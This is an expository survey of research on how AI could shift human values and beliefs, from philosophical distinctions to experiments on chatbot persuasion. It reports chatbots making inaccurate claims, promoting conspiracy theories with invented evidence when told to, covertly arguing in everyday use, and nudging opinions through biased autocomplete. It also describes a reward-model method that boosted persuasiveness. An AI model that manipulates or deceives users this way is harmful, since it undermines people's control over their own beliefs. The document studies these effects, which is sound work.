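# Routes by which advanced AI could alter human values and beliefs

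## What it means to alter someone's values, and by which routes

People's values and beliefs change over a lifetime, influenced by parents, friends, employers, religions, advertisers, and some illnesses and medicines. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could add to these influences by two routes. In the social route, chatbots and the content they produce reach people through the senses, by words, images, relationships and the surrounding culture. In the biological route, AI could speed up work on drugs, brain implants and gene editing, which act on the brain or the genome directly. The social route already reaches many people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, estimates that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content every day.

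Whether social influence or direct action on the brain carries the greater risk depends on two separate questions. The first is whether words and social contact can bring about at least one seriously harmful change. The second is whether at least one change, harmful or harmless, can be brought about only by acting on the brain. The answer to both can be yes. For example, a demagogue may be able to persuade a country to go to war and still be unable to stop a listener from feeling pain by talking to them.

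The answers affect what to work on first. However powerful future implants turn out to be, protecting human values can wait until neurotechnology is much further along only if social influence can't do serious harm. And if some changes can only be made biologically, defences against bad arguments and flattery won't prevent them.

### Beliefs, attitudes and values

A belief is what a person takes to be true. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as a policy or a candidate. A value is what a person cares about for its own sake, or uses as a standard for judging other things. Choices depend on both beliefs and values. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a Cardiff University essay on decisions that change the person who makes them, illustrates this with the decision to take an umbrella, which depends on how likely rain seems and how much one minds getting wet.

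Suppose a proposed meat tax would cost a voter's household £100 a year (the figures here are invented). She thinks the tax would spare five animals a year for each household that pays, and sparing one animal is worth £10 to her. The benefit comes to £50, so she opposes the tax. Then a chatbot shows her good evidence that the tax would spare 15 animals per household. The benefit is now £150, so she supports the tax, although her concern for animals hasn't changed.

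In a second case, she starts from the same point and the facts don't change, but over some months she comes to care more about animals, and sparing one becomes worth £25 to her. Sparing five is then worth £125, so she again supports the tax. A pollster who asked only about the tax would record the same change of attitude in both cases.

One way to tell the two apart is to show her that the figure of 15 was wrong. If only her belief changed, the old attitude should return. If her value changed, the new attitude should survive the correction, and the same concern should show up in other choices, such as those about leather or hunting. In practice, changes in belief and value are hard to separate. Learning what a pig can feel changes a person's beliefs, and it is also one of the ordinary ways people start to care about pigs.

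False beliefs can harm someone without changing her values, by leading her to act against what she cares about. Most fraud works this way. A changed value is harder for her to undo on her own than a false belief, because the standard she would use to judge the change has also changed.

### The routes, from a single argument to the genome

We can roughly order the routes by how direct they are. A more direct route depends less on the person's own understanding to produce its effect.

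A single argument has to work through that understanding. It acts mainly on beliefs, and through them on attitudes. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers, and found signs that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could tie an AI limited to human speed and message length. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments with consistent results, in which chatbots instructed to avoid facts were far less persuasive.

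A long relationship with a chatbot affects a person's trust and habits, including whom she asks first and what she no longer checks. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) review research on persuasion by language models, the systems behind chatbots. They expect that people who treat these systems as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners might come to defer to them. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent research suggests that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its output persuasive. If a chatbot has planned the voter's meals for two years, its choice of recipes could shift her sense of what people like her eat, without any need to argue about a meat tax.

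Cultural change alters what a whole society treats as normal, admirable or unthinkable. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) starts from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's account, in which a society acquires some values, abandons others, and redistributes the ones it has among its members. This is less direct than an argument in one sense, because nobody has to address the voter in particular. But her children will absorb the new norms before they have any standards of their own to test them against, so their own judgement will play a smaller part.

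A drug can change a person's mood, fear, craving or drive even if she has no idea what she has swallowed, because it acts on chemical signalling between nerve cells, wherever in the brain its molecules take effect, rather than through her understanding. No drug instils a specific view, such as support for a meat tax. At most, a drug might change how much things matter to her, while her surroundings would determine which things those were.

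Brain stimulation and implants change the activity of particular regions or circuits, using electrodes inside the skull or devices outside it. They can be targeted more narrowly than a drug, and an operator can adjust them or switch them off. Gene editing changes DNA, which affects the proteins that cells make and, in an embryo, how the brain grows. It is the route that changes biology most directly, but its effects on behaviour are probably among the slowest to appear. Editing an embryo would change the dispositions a person starts with rather than alter their values, since an embryo has no values yet.

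### When a change of values is harmful

A change in someone's values could be judged harmful if the new values are worse, but people disagree about which values are worse. If the voter comes to care more about animals, a vegan will call it progress and a cattle farmer may call it corruption. The same problem arises with aligned AI, which tries to do what the people it serves want. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, has asked how to stop even aligned AI from accidentally corrupting human values. Roger Dearnaley, another writer on the subject, has pointed out that a change one ethical system considers corruption can be an improvement according to another.

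Asking the person concerned does not settle it either. The Cardiff University essay gives the example of someone who is deciding whether to have a child and expects parenthood to change her values. She can judge by her present values or her future ones, but neither set is neutral.

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, therefore looks at how the change came about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, she argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to cause both. Her examples are all of people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive psychological techniques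 and psychoactive substances on its members. Both end up with the same value, but on Ammann's account they differ in how far they directed the process and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it.

Her third case is closest to present-day AI. A recommendation algorithm feeds Finley videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to learn anything, and the algorithm serves a company's commercial interests. Ammann places this case between the other two. In Elsa's case, the cult used social pressure and drugs together. There is no reason to expect that anyone who set out to change people's values with AI would use only one route either.

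Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a paradox that seems to rule out Daniel's change being his own doing. If his new values follow from his old ones, he has only worked out the implications of who he already was. If they conflict with his old values or have nothing to do with them, he has changed, but not through his own agency. Callard answers that the steps towards a new value can make sense in light of that value, even while the person trying to acquire it only half grasps it. If that is right, a change of values can be both real and self-directed, as Ammann's distinction requires.

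Ammann accepts that her test will sometimes forbid good changes, but thinks that giving it up would risk much worse. For example, pressing a button that made everyone in the world oppose war would be illegitimate on her test, however good the result, because nobody would have had a say in the change or a way to reverse it. She also calls her account provisional. One gap in it is that the preferences by which people direct their own development come partly from employers, governments and others who had their own reasons for instilling them, so self-direction is a matter of degree from the start.

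Ammann's requirement is that AI should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that froze today's values in place, an outcome known as value lock-in, would prevent legitimate changes and so fail the requirement even if it never misled anybody.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Research on chatbots also distinguishes persuasion from manipulation, though researchers use the word "persuasion" differently. Jones and Bergen use it roughly to mean changing someone's mind by communication, whether the reasons offered are good or bad, and they divide it into two kinds. Rational persuasion works openly, through reason, evidence and sound argument. Manipulation works covertly, by exploiting vulnerabilities in how a person makes decisions, and includes deception, which works by producing false beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026)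 makes the same division and adds a test, which is that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the listener's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses the listener's capacity to reason. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something quite different.

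The wide sense is more practical for interpreting experiments because, as Jones and Bergen note, a person or model told to change somebody's mind will probably use a mixture of both. The distinction still matters morally. Bengio and colleagues report that many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself, because people under its influence are not in control of their own behaviour.

Jones and Bergen suspect that in many cases there is "no bright line", and they give the selective use of facts as an example. A chatbot might tell the voter ten true things about slaughterhouses and nothing about what a meat tax would do to poor families. She could confirm each statement and still miss the selection, because she would not see what was left out. The volume of information raises a similar doubt. If AI wins arguments by supplying information faster than people can, some of its success may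 come from claims that the listener had no time to check, and in the voter experiments not all of the AI's claims were true.

Ordinary definitions of lying and manipulation are also hard to apply to language models, because they depend on what the speaker believes and intends, and researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs or intentions at all. Jones and Bergen drop this condition for deception, but a model's accidental errors then count as deception too.

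Bengio and colleagues call the distinction "contentious" in practice, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks cannot reliably distinguish helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation. That seems right for cases in the middle, but a fraudster's fake emergency call is clearly manipulation and an open argument with checkable sources clearly isn't. The unclear cases are mostly a problem for people who write rules or train models, since a measure strict enough to catch them will probably also catch some good teaching.

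### How studies measure a change of mind

In most experiments on AI persuasion, as Bengio and colleagues describe them, participants say how far they agree with a statement, read a text or talk with a chatbot, and then answer again. A control group that talks about something else shows how much answers would have changed anyway. Studies report the result in one of three units, which are easy to confuse.

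The simplest unit for measuring a change in values is a point on the rating scale. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. When the chatbot pushed for stricter judgement, the average rating rose 1.25 points, from 3.19 to 4.44, or about 16% of the scale's range.

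In the experiments that Vanguard describes, a chatbot moved Trump supporters in the United States almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and about one respondent in 25, or four percentage points, switched voting intention. These similar numbers measure different things. The first is an average, which can rise by four points because everyone moved slightly or because a few people moved a long way, while the second is the share of people who switched. Strictly speaking, only the second is in percentage points, but some researchers also use the term for average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, so it is worth checking which is meant.

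The standard deviation (SD) measures how much the answers in a group vary. Dividing an effect by the SD allows comparison between studies that use different scales, but the result depends on which ratings the SD comes from. In the study by Teng and colleagues, a change of 1.25 points is about 1.4 SD using the spread of the first ratings and about 0.8 SD using the spread of the later ones. The published figure is 1.58. The first ratings varied unusually little because this comparison included only ratings from the lower half of the scale, and when ratings vary little, a modest change in points can equal a large number of SDs.

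Converting a shift in standard deviations (SD) into percentage points of support gives only a rough figure. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes on an economic policy by 0.36 SD. If attitudes follow a bell curve and exactly half the group starts out in favour, about 14% of the group starts less than 0.36 SD below the line between opposing and favouring the policy. Moving everyone up by 0.36 SD brings those people over the line, so support rises from 50% to 64%. Kalla gives the equivalent on a yes/no question as 21 points. The two figures can differ because the true one depends on the question and on how many people start close to the line. For the experiment's much smaller effect, 0.034 SD from eight weeks of covert persuasion, the same calculation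 gives 1.4 points, compared with a reported 1.

None of these units shows whether a change lasts, so researchers have to question participants again later. Vanguard reports that in the voter studies, about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Teng and colleagues followed up after 14 to 16 days and found no significant fading. In an experiment on conspiracy theories listed by Bengio and colleagues, the effect was still present after two months. Long relationships and cultural change take effect over years, so follow-ups of this length can provide little evidence about them.

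## Experiments in which AI argues for political and factual claims

The most direct evidence on the social route comes from experiments in which a chatbot argues for a position assigned by researchers. Most of these experiments measure attitudes, and some measure beliefs. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. It appeared in *Science* in December 2025, at the same time as a related study of elections in *Nature*.

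### How far one conversation moves people

The British study used the design described earlier, with ratings from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation and a control group. Participants exchanged 2 to 10 turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position on a political issue. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven turns and nine minutes.

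Across all the set-ups, a conversation moved attitudes by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had started out opposed. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move attitudes by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among opponents.

People who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved 6.1 points, while those who talked with the model moved 2.9 points more.

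Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to shift. In the *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a brief chat moved voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. In the United States, the shift was almost four points after about six minutes of conversation, according to Petrova's *AI can change political opinions* (2025). That is about a quarter of the 15.2 points by which opponents of a policy moved in the British study. One likely reason is that American voters already knew a great deal about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, whereas few people have thought hard about most of the 707 policy questions. Even so, Petrova notes that the chatbots in these studies were often more persuasive than television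 advertisements.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant. The table shows the effect without each change and how many points the change added.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
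| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The second and third rows are forms of post-training, which is training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from its main body of text. In one method, the researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this had no significant effect on persuasiveness. In the other, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate "reward model" to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

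This second method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. This matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. So a group with little money could probably build a persuasive chatbot and avoid any limits the large companies place on theirs.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-term gains in persuasion are likely to come more from post-training and instructions than from larger models. Their best evidence is a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believe to be the same size. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, while their fitted curve predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. However, OpenAI did not publish what it changed between the two versions, so outsiders cannot tell which part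 of the training was responsible. The researchers' own persuasion method also added much less to the persuasiveness of commercial models than to that of open-source ones. It is safer to conclude that a commercial model's size is a poor guide to how persuasive it will be.

The instructions were easier to compare because the researchers assigned them at random. The basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's own experiences first, a technique called deep canvassing. The model was most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, 27% more so than with the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing were less persuasive than the basic instruction.

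Information about the participant made the least difference. The researchers gave models the person's initial rating, a written explanation of it, and in some versions nine facts such as age, gender and party. The gain was reliably above zero but only about 5% of the original effect, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Earlier experiments had similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 user data and found no significant difference between tailored and untailored messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message, although the much larger British study contradicts their finding on interaction.

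Personalisation may still matter, because these experiments tested only whether it helps to know something about people in advance. They did not test how much it helps to respond to what people say, since even a chatbot with no background information can answer a participant's latest objection. Nor did any of them give a model what it might learn from months of someone's confidences, which is much more than nine facts and a short explanation. The results therefore count against the familiar worry about political messages built from demographic data, but provide little evidence about a chatbot that knows its user well.

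### AI against expert human persuaders

A shift of nine points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. It is the revised version of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the preprint mentioned earlier. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and the University of Oxford first released that preprint in June 2026. The revised paper covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not learn whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

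The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

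The AI beat all four groups, leading the ordinary members by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. Then 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points afterwards. Because averages can hide exceptional individuals, the researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 participants in these first two rounds. The best of them, a coached debater, was four points below the AI.

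In the last experiment, participants had a conversation about the charity Save the Children, then could donate any part of a £1 bonus and keep the rest. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. Most of the 14.7p difference between the AI and the canvassers came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI.

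The format probably helped the AI. The conversations were typed exchanges between strangers, and the software stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or starting to write before the other person had replied. In person, a canvasser can also use facial expressions and tone of voice, and a friend can draw on years of trust. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people the listener already knows might be more persuasive. However, the experimental conditions were fairly close to those of campaigns that already work by text message.

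### The supply of claims as an explanation

The best-supported explanation for the AI's advantage is that it made more claims. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as figures or reported events. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to supply facts, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Over the whole study, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and for 75% among the commercial models.

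Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the election study reports that facts and evidence about policy persuaded voters more than arguments about a candidate's personality did.

This correlation could still be misleading, because a model that makes more claims may also write better in other ways. In the 2026 study, researchers ran a closer test by limiting some AI persuaders to the pace of the human debaters. A typical reply fell from 294 words, delivered almost at once, to about 55 words after a minute and a half. The number of claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. Participants also rated the slower AI lower, mainly on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, with a smaller drop in how understood they felt.

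This test changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something other than the number of claims also had an effect. The number of claims looks like a large part of the explanation, but not all of it.

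It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might add a little, that a longer list might be more likely to include an argument a given person cares about, or that people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The explanation matters for whether this counts as manipulation, because someone persuaded by the length of the list, rather than by an argument that bears on her concerns, has not responded to a reason.

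### When the claims or the conclusions are false

The AIs' arguments often included false claims. In the 2025 study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate, meaning that they scored above 50 out of 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The more persuasive set-ups tended to produce less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

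The false claims do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect after accounting for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on both of the December 2025 studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Most likely, a model pushed to make more and more claims runs short of good ones.

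Nature Asia reports that in all three countries of the election study, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025) find this worrying in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two studies. They suggest that it comes from imbalances in what the models "know", and note that it happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

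Most policy questions have true arguments on both sides, so a harder test is whether AI can persuade people of something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. Fact-checking in the first three experiments classed 91% of the theories as false.

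In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. When it argued for a theory, participants' belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100, and when it argued against, belief fell by 12.1. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. The standard version of GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, produced similar results and agreed to promote the theory 97% of the time. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those who heard the case against.

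Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when arguing for one. In a later experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a conversation against it, but rose by less than nine points after a conversation in favour, whichever model was used. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe.

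The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model's effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to support. But the effect was also smaller in conversations where the model did argue for the theory.

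This may look inconsistent with the finding that false claims add no persuasive power. One plausible explanation is that there are plenty of true claims in favour of a tax or a housing policy, so a model gains little by inventing false ones, but far fewer in favour of a faked moon landing. An instruction to be accurate would therefore rule out many more of the claims a model could use for a false conclusion than for a defensible one.

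The instruction is only a partial defence, because the remaining 4.6 points came largely from true statements. The model could pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context, as the chatbot in the earlier example did when it told a voter ten true things about slaughterhouses.

Companies' own safeguards vary in how well they work. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted conspiracy theories when told to, and raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that developers can build a capable model that resists such instructions, but one company's safeguards don't protect people from someone who uses a different model.

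After the conversations in which the AI argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people almost six points more sceptical than at the start, so these beliefs were not hard to undo. But the conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came within minutes, from a system that had the full transcript, to people who had just been told that they had probably received false information. A voter who hears a false claim from a campaign's chatbot is unlikely to get a similar correction.

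### How long the change lasts

Even without a correction, opinions move partway back toward where they started. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, which is within the range that Vanguard reported for the voter studies.

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same issues again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, their earlier conversation with the AI or a canvasser had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

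A shift of 1.9 points after ten months is small for any one person, though it is surprising that a single chat of about 15 minutes still had any effect by then. If a campaign wanted to change how people vote in the spring, a conversation the previous summer would achieve very little, but one in the final week might achieve a lot. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would build on each other or simply restore what had faded.

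### What these conversations leave untested

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part in research, and nearly all were paid. In the election experiments, as Nature Asia points out, people also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This may have put them on their guard, in which case the results underestimate the AI's effect. But they also gave the chatbot several minutes of attention that it might never get elsewhere. In both of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-heavy political argument outside a survey. This difference in attention may well be the larger problem, since Kalla's eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion changed people's views very little.

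The conspiracy experiments also included only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100, so the results don't show whether AI could persuade a firm sceptic or make a firm believer more certain.

Most of these experiments measured opinions about policies, candidates and events rather than values. The donations come closest to showing what people care about, but the AI had instructions to describe what a donation achieves in practice. Someone who gave an extra 21p may therefore have changed only her beliefs, like the voter who learned more about the meat tax. Experiments on moral judgement, such as the one by Teng and colleagues, test values more directly.

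## Influence during everyday use of chatbots and writing assistants

Participants in the survey experiments talked about politics because researchers paid them to. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under this kind of "enforced exposure". Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a week of meals hasn't agreed to a debate and probably won't start one. An AI could still influence her by slipping an argument into an answer, suggesting the next words of something she is writing, or giving her a slanted summary.

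### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best evidence on hidden arguments is Kalla's preregistered field experiment of November 2026, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

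The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (one percentage point on a yes/no question), compared with 0.36 standard deviations (21 points) for the single open conversation.

AI could change these participants' minds about the policy in the open conversation, so stubbornness can't explain why the hidden arguments had so little effect. Either the topic seldom came up, or an argument inserted into another task is less persuasive than a whole conversation about the policy.

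The average shift is the share of users who raised the topic multiplied by the average effect on those users. If everyone raised it, the hidden arguments had less than a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. If the hidden arguments were just as strong, only about 9% of users encountered them. Both factors probably contributed, but rare exposure seems likely to explain much of the difference, since few people bring up economic policy while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

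*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, also suggests that hiding the intention to persuade doesn't weaken an argument much. An AI that had no instruction to persuade, but could still supply relevant facts and counterarguments, lowered belief by 11.6 points out of 100. When researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points. Neither result differed detectably from that of the standard set-up. However, these were full conversations about the conspiracy theory, which gave the AI far more room to argue than a remark in the middle of another task would.

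Kalla's smaller estimate is also uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 SD. The true effect of the hidden arguments could then range from slightly below zero to about 0.12 SD. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would narrow this range, but it would probably still include zero.

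### How many people an open campaign would have to reach

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because users can refuse an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. But an open campaign could have as much total effect as a hidden one without reaching everyone.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users. Hidden persuasion of all of them would change about 10,000 answers to the yes/no question. Open conversations change 21 answers in every 100, so an open campaign would need to reach about 48,000 users, or about 5%, to change as many. The table shows how much this figure depends on the assumptions.

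| Assumption | Share of users an open campaign must reach |
|---|---|
| Yes/no question, 1 point against 21 | 5% |
| Attitude scale, 0.034 SD against 0.36 SD | 9% |
| Attitude scale, if 60% of the open conversation's effect fades | 24% |
| Attitude scale, if the hidden effect is really 0.12 SD | 33% |

The first two rows differ partly because of rounding. A reported shift of one point could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the first row could be anywhere from 2% to 7%. The open conversation also moved the yes/no answers further than a shift of 0.36 SD normally would.

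The third row allows for fading at about the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found over a month. The hidden arguments were spread over eight weeks, so some of their effect may have faded by the end. If participants in the open group answered soon after their conversation, the comparison overstates how well the open approach works relative to the hidden one.

All four rows are based on the assumption that people who agree to an open conversation are as easy to persuade as people whom a researcher assigned to one. This is doubtful, because people who volunteer to argue about economic policy with a chatbot may have firmer views than most or already agree with it. However, an open campaign could focus on undecided people in places where the result is close, while hidden persuasion reaches only people who happen to mention the subject.

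### Suggested words in a writing assistant

Writing assistants have an advantage over the hidden chatbot because their users are already thinking about the subject. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI that the researchers had set up to favour one side offered to complete their sentences.

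According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, whether it leaned left or right. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale's range, or 12.5 points out of 100, slightly more than the average effect of an openly persuasive conversation in the large British study, though the comparison is rough because the issues and scales were different.

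Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own views. The researchers tried warning people about the bias before the task and telling them about it afterwards, but "nothing helped", according to Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on the study.

The suggestions also had more effect than similar content that participants read as static text. Writing might change an opinion more than reading does for several reasons. A reader can compare someone else's claim with what she already thinks and reject it, but a writer who accepts a suggestion has to build her next sentence on it. She therefore starts looking for reasons in its favour, and is likely to find ones that matter to her. She may also work out what she thinks partly from what she has just written, or be reluctant to contradict it when surveyed a few minutes later.

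These explanations can't be complete, because attitudes shifted even when participants didn't accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news. A suggestion that appears mid-sentence can influence what a person considers next, whether or not she uses it. Suppose the voter in the earlier example types "A meat tax would" and the assistant offers "hit poor families hardest". She might delete those words and write her own, but she is now thinking about poor families, when she might otherwise have written about animals.

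Participants in these experiments wrote on assigned topics, so all of them were exposed to the bias, and they took the survey straight after the task. The results show that a biased assistant can shift people's opinions on the subject they are writing about. The effect across a population would depend on how often people write about contested subjects such as fracking, which few emails discuss.

### Slant in ordinary summaries

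A chatbot's answers can also be slanted when nobody has asked for a slant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) call this latent bias in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, and tested it with 1,912 Americans. Participants read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first university departments of ethnic studies. They then answered related opinion questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

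Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries and others read summaries by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers instructed the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For two other versions, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All versions were factually accurate.

Readers of the default summaries scored 3.57 on average, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia, a difference of 0.14 SD, or 2.5% of the scale's range. The deliberately liberal summaries raised the average to 3.67, and the conservative ones lowered it to 3.36.

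The result for the default summaries is fragile. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant difference from Wikipedia in any group. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, so a real overall effect could be missed this way, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within the groups. The liberal summaries moved readers of every ideology, while the conservative ones clearly moved only conservatives. Wikipedia is not a neutral standard, so the experiment shows that the two sources differ but not which of them is slanted.

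Still, 0.14 SD from two short texts is about four times the shift that Kalla found after eight weeks. Exposure probably explains much of the difference too, since everyone in the history experiment read about the subject and answered questions on it immediately. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release on the study, calls the effects "modest" but suggests that they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts, though nobody has shown this. In Kalla's experiment, influence had eight weeks to build up and the total was small, but there was little to compound if the topic seldom came up.

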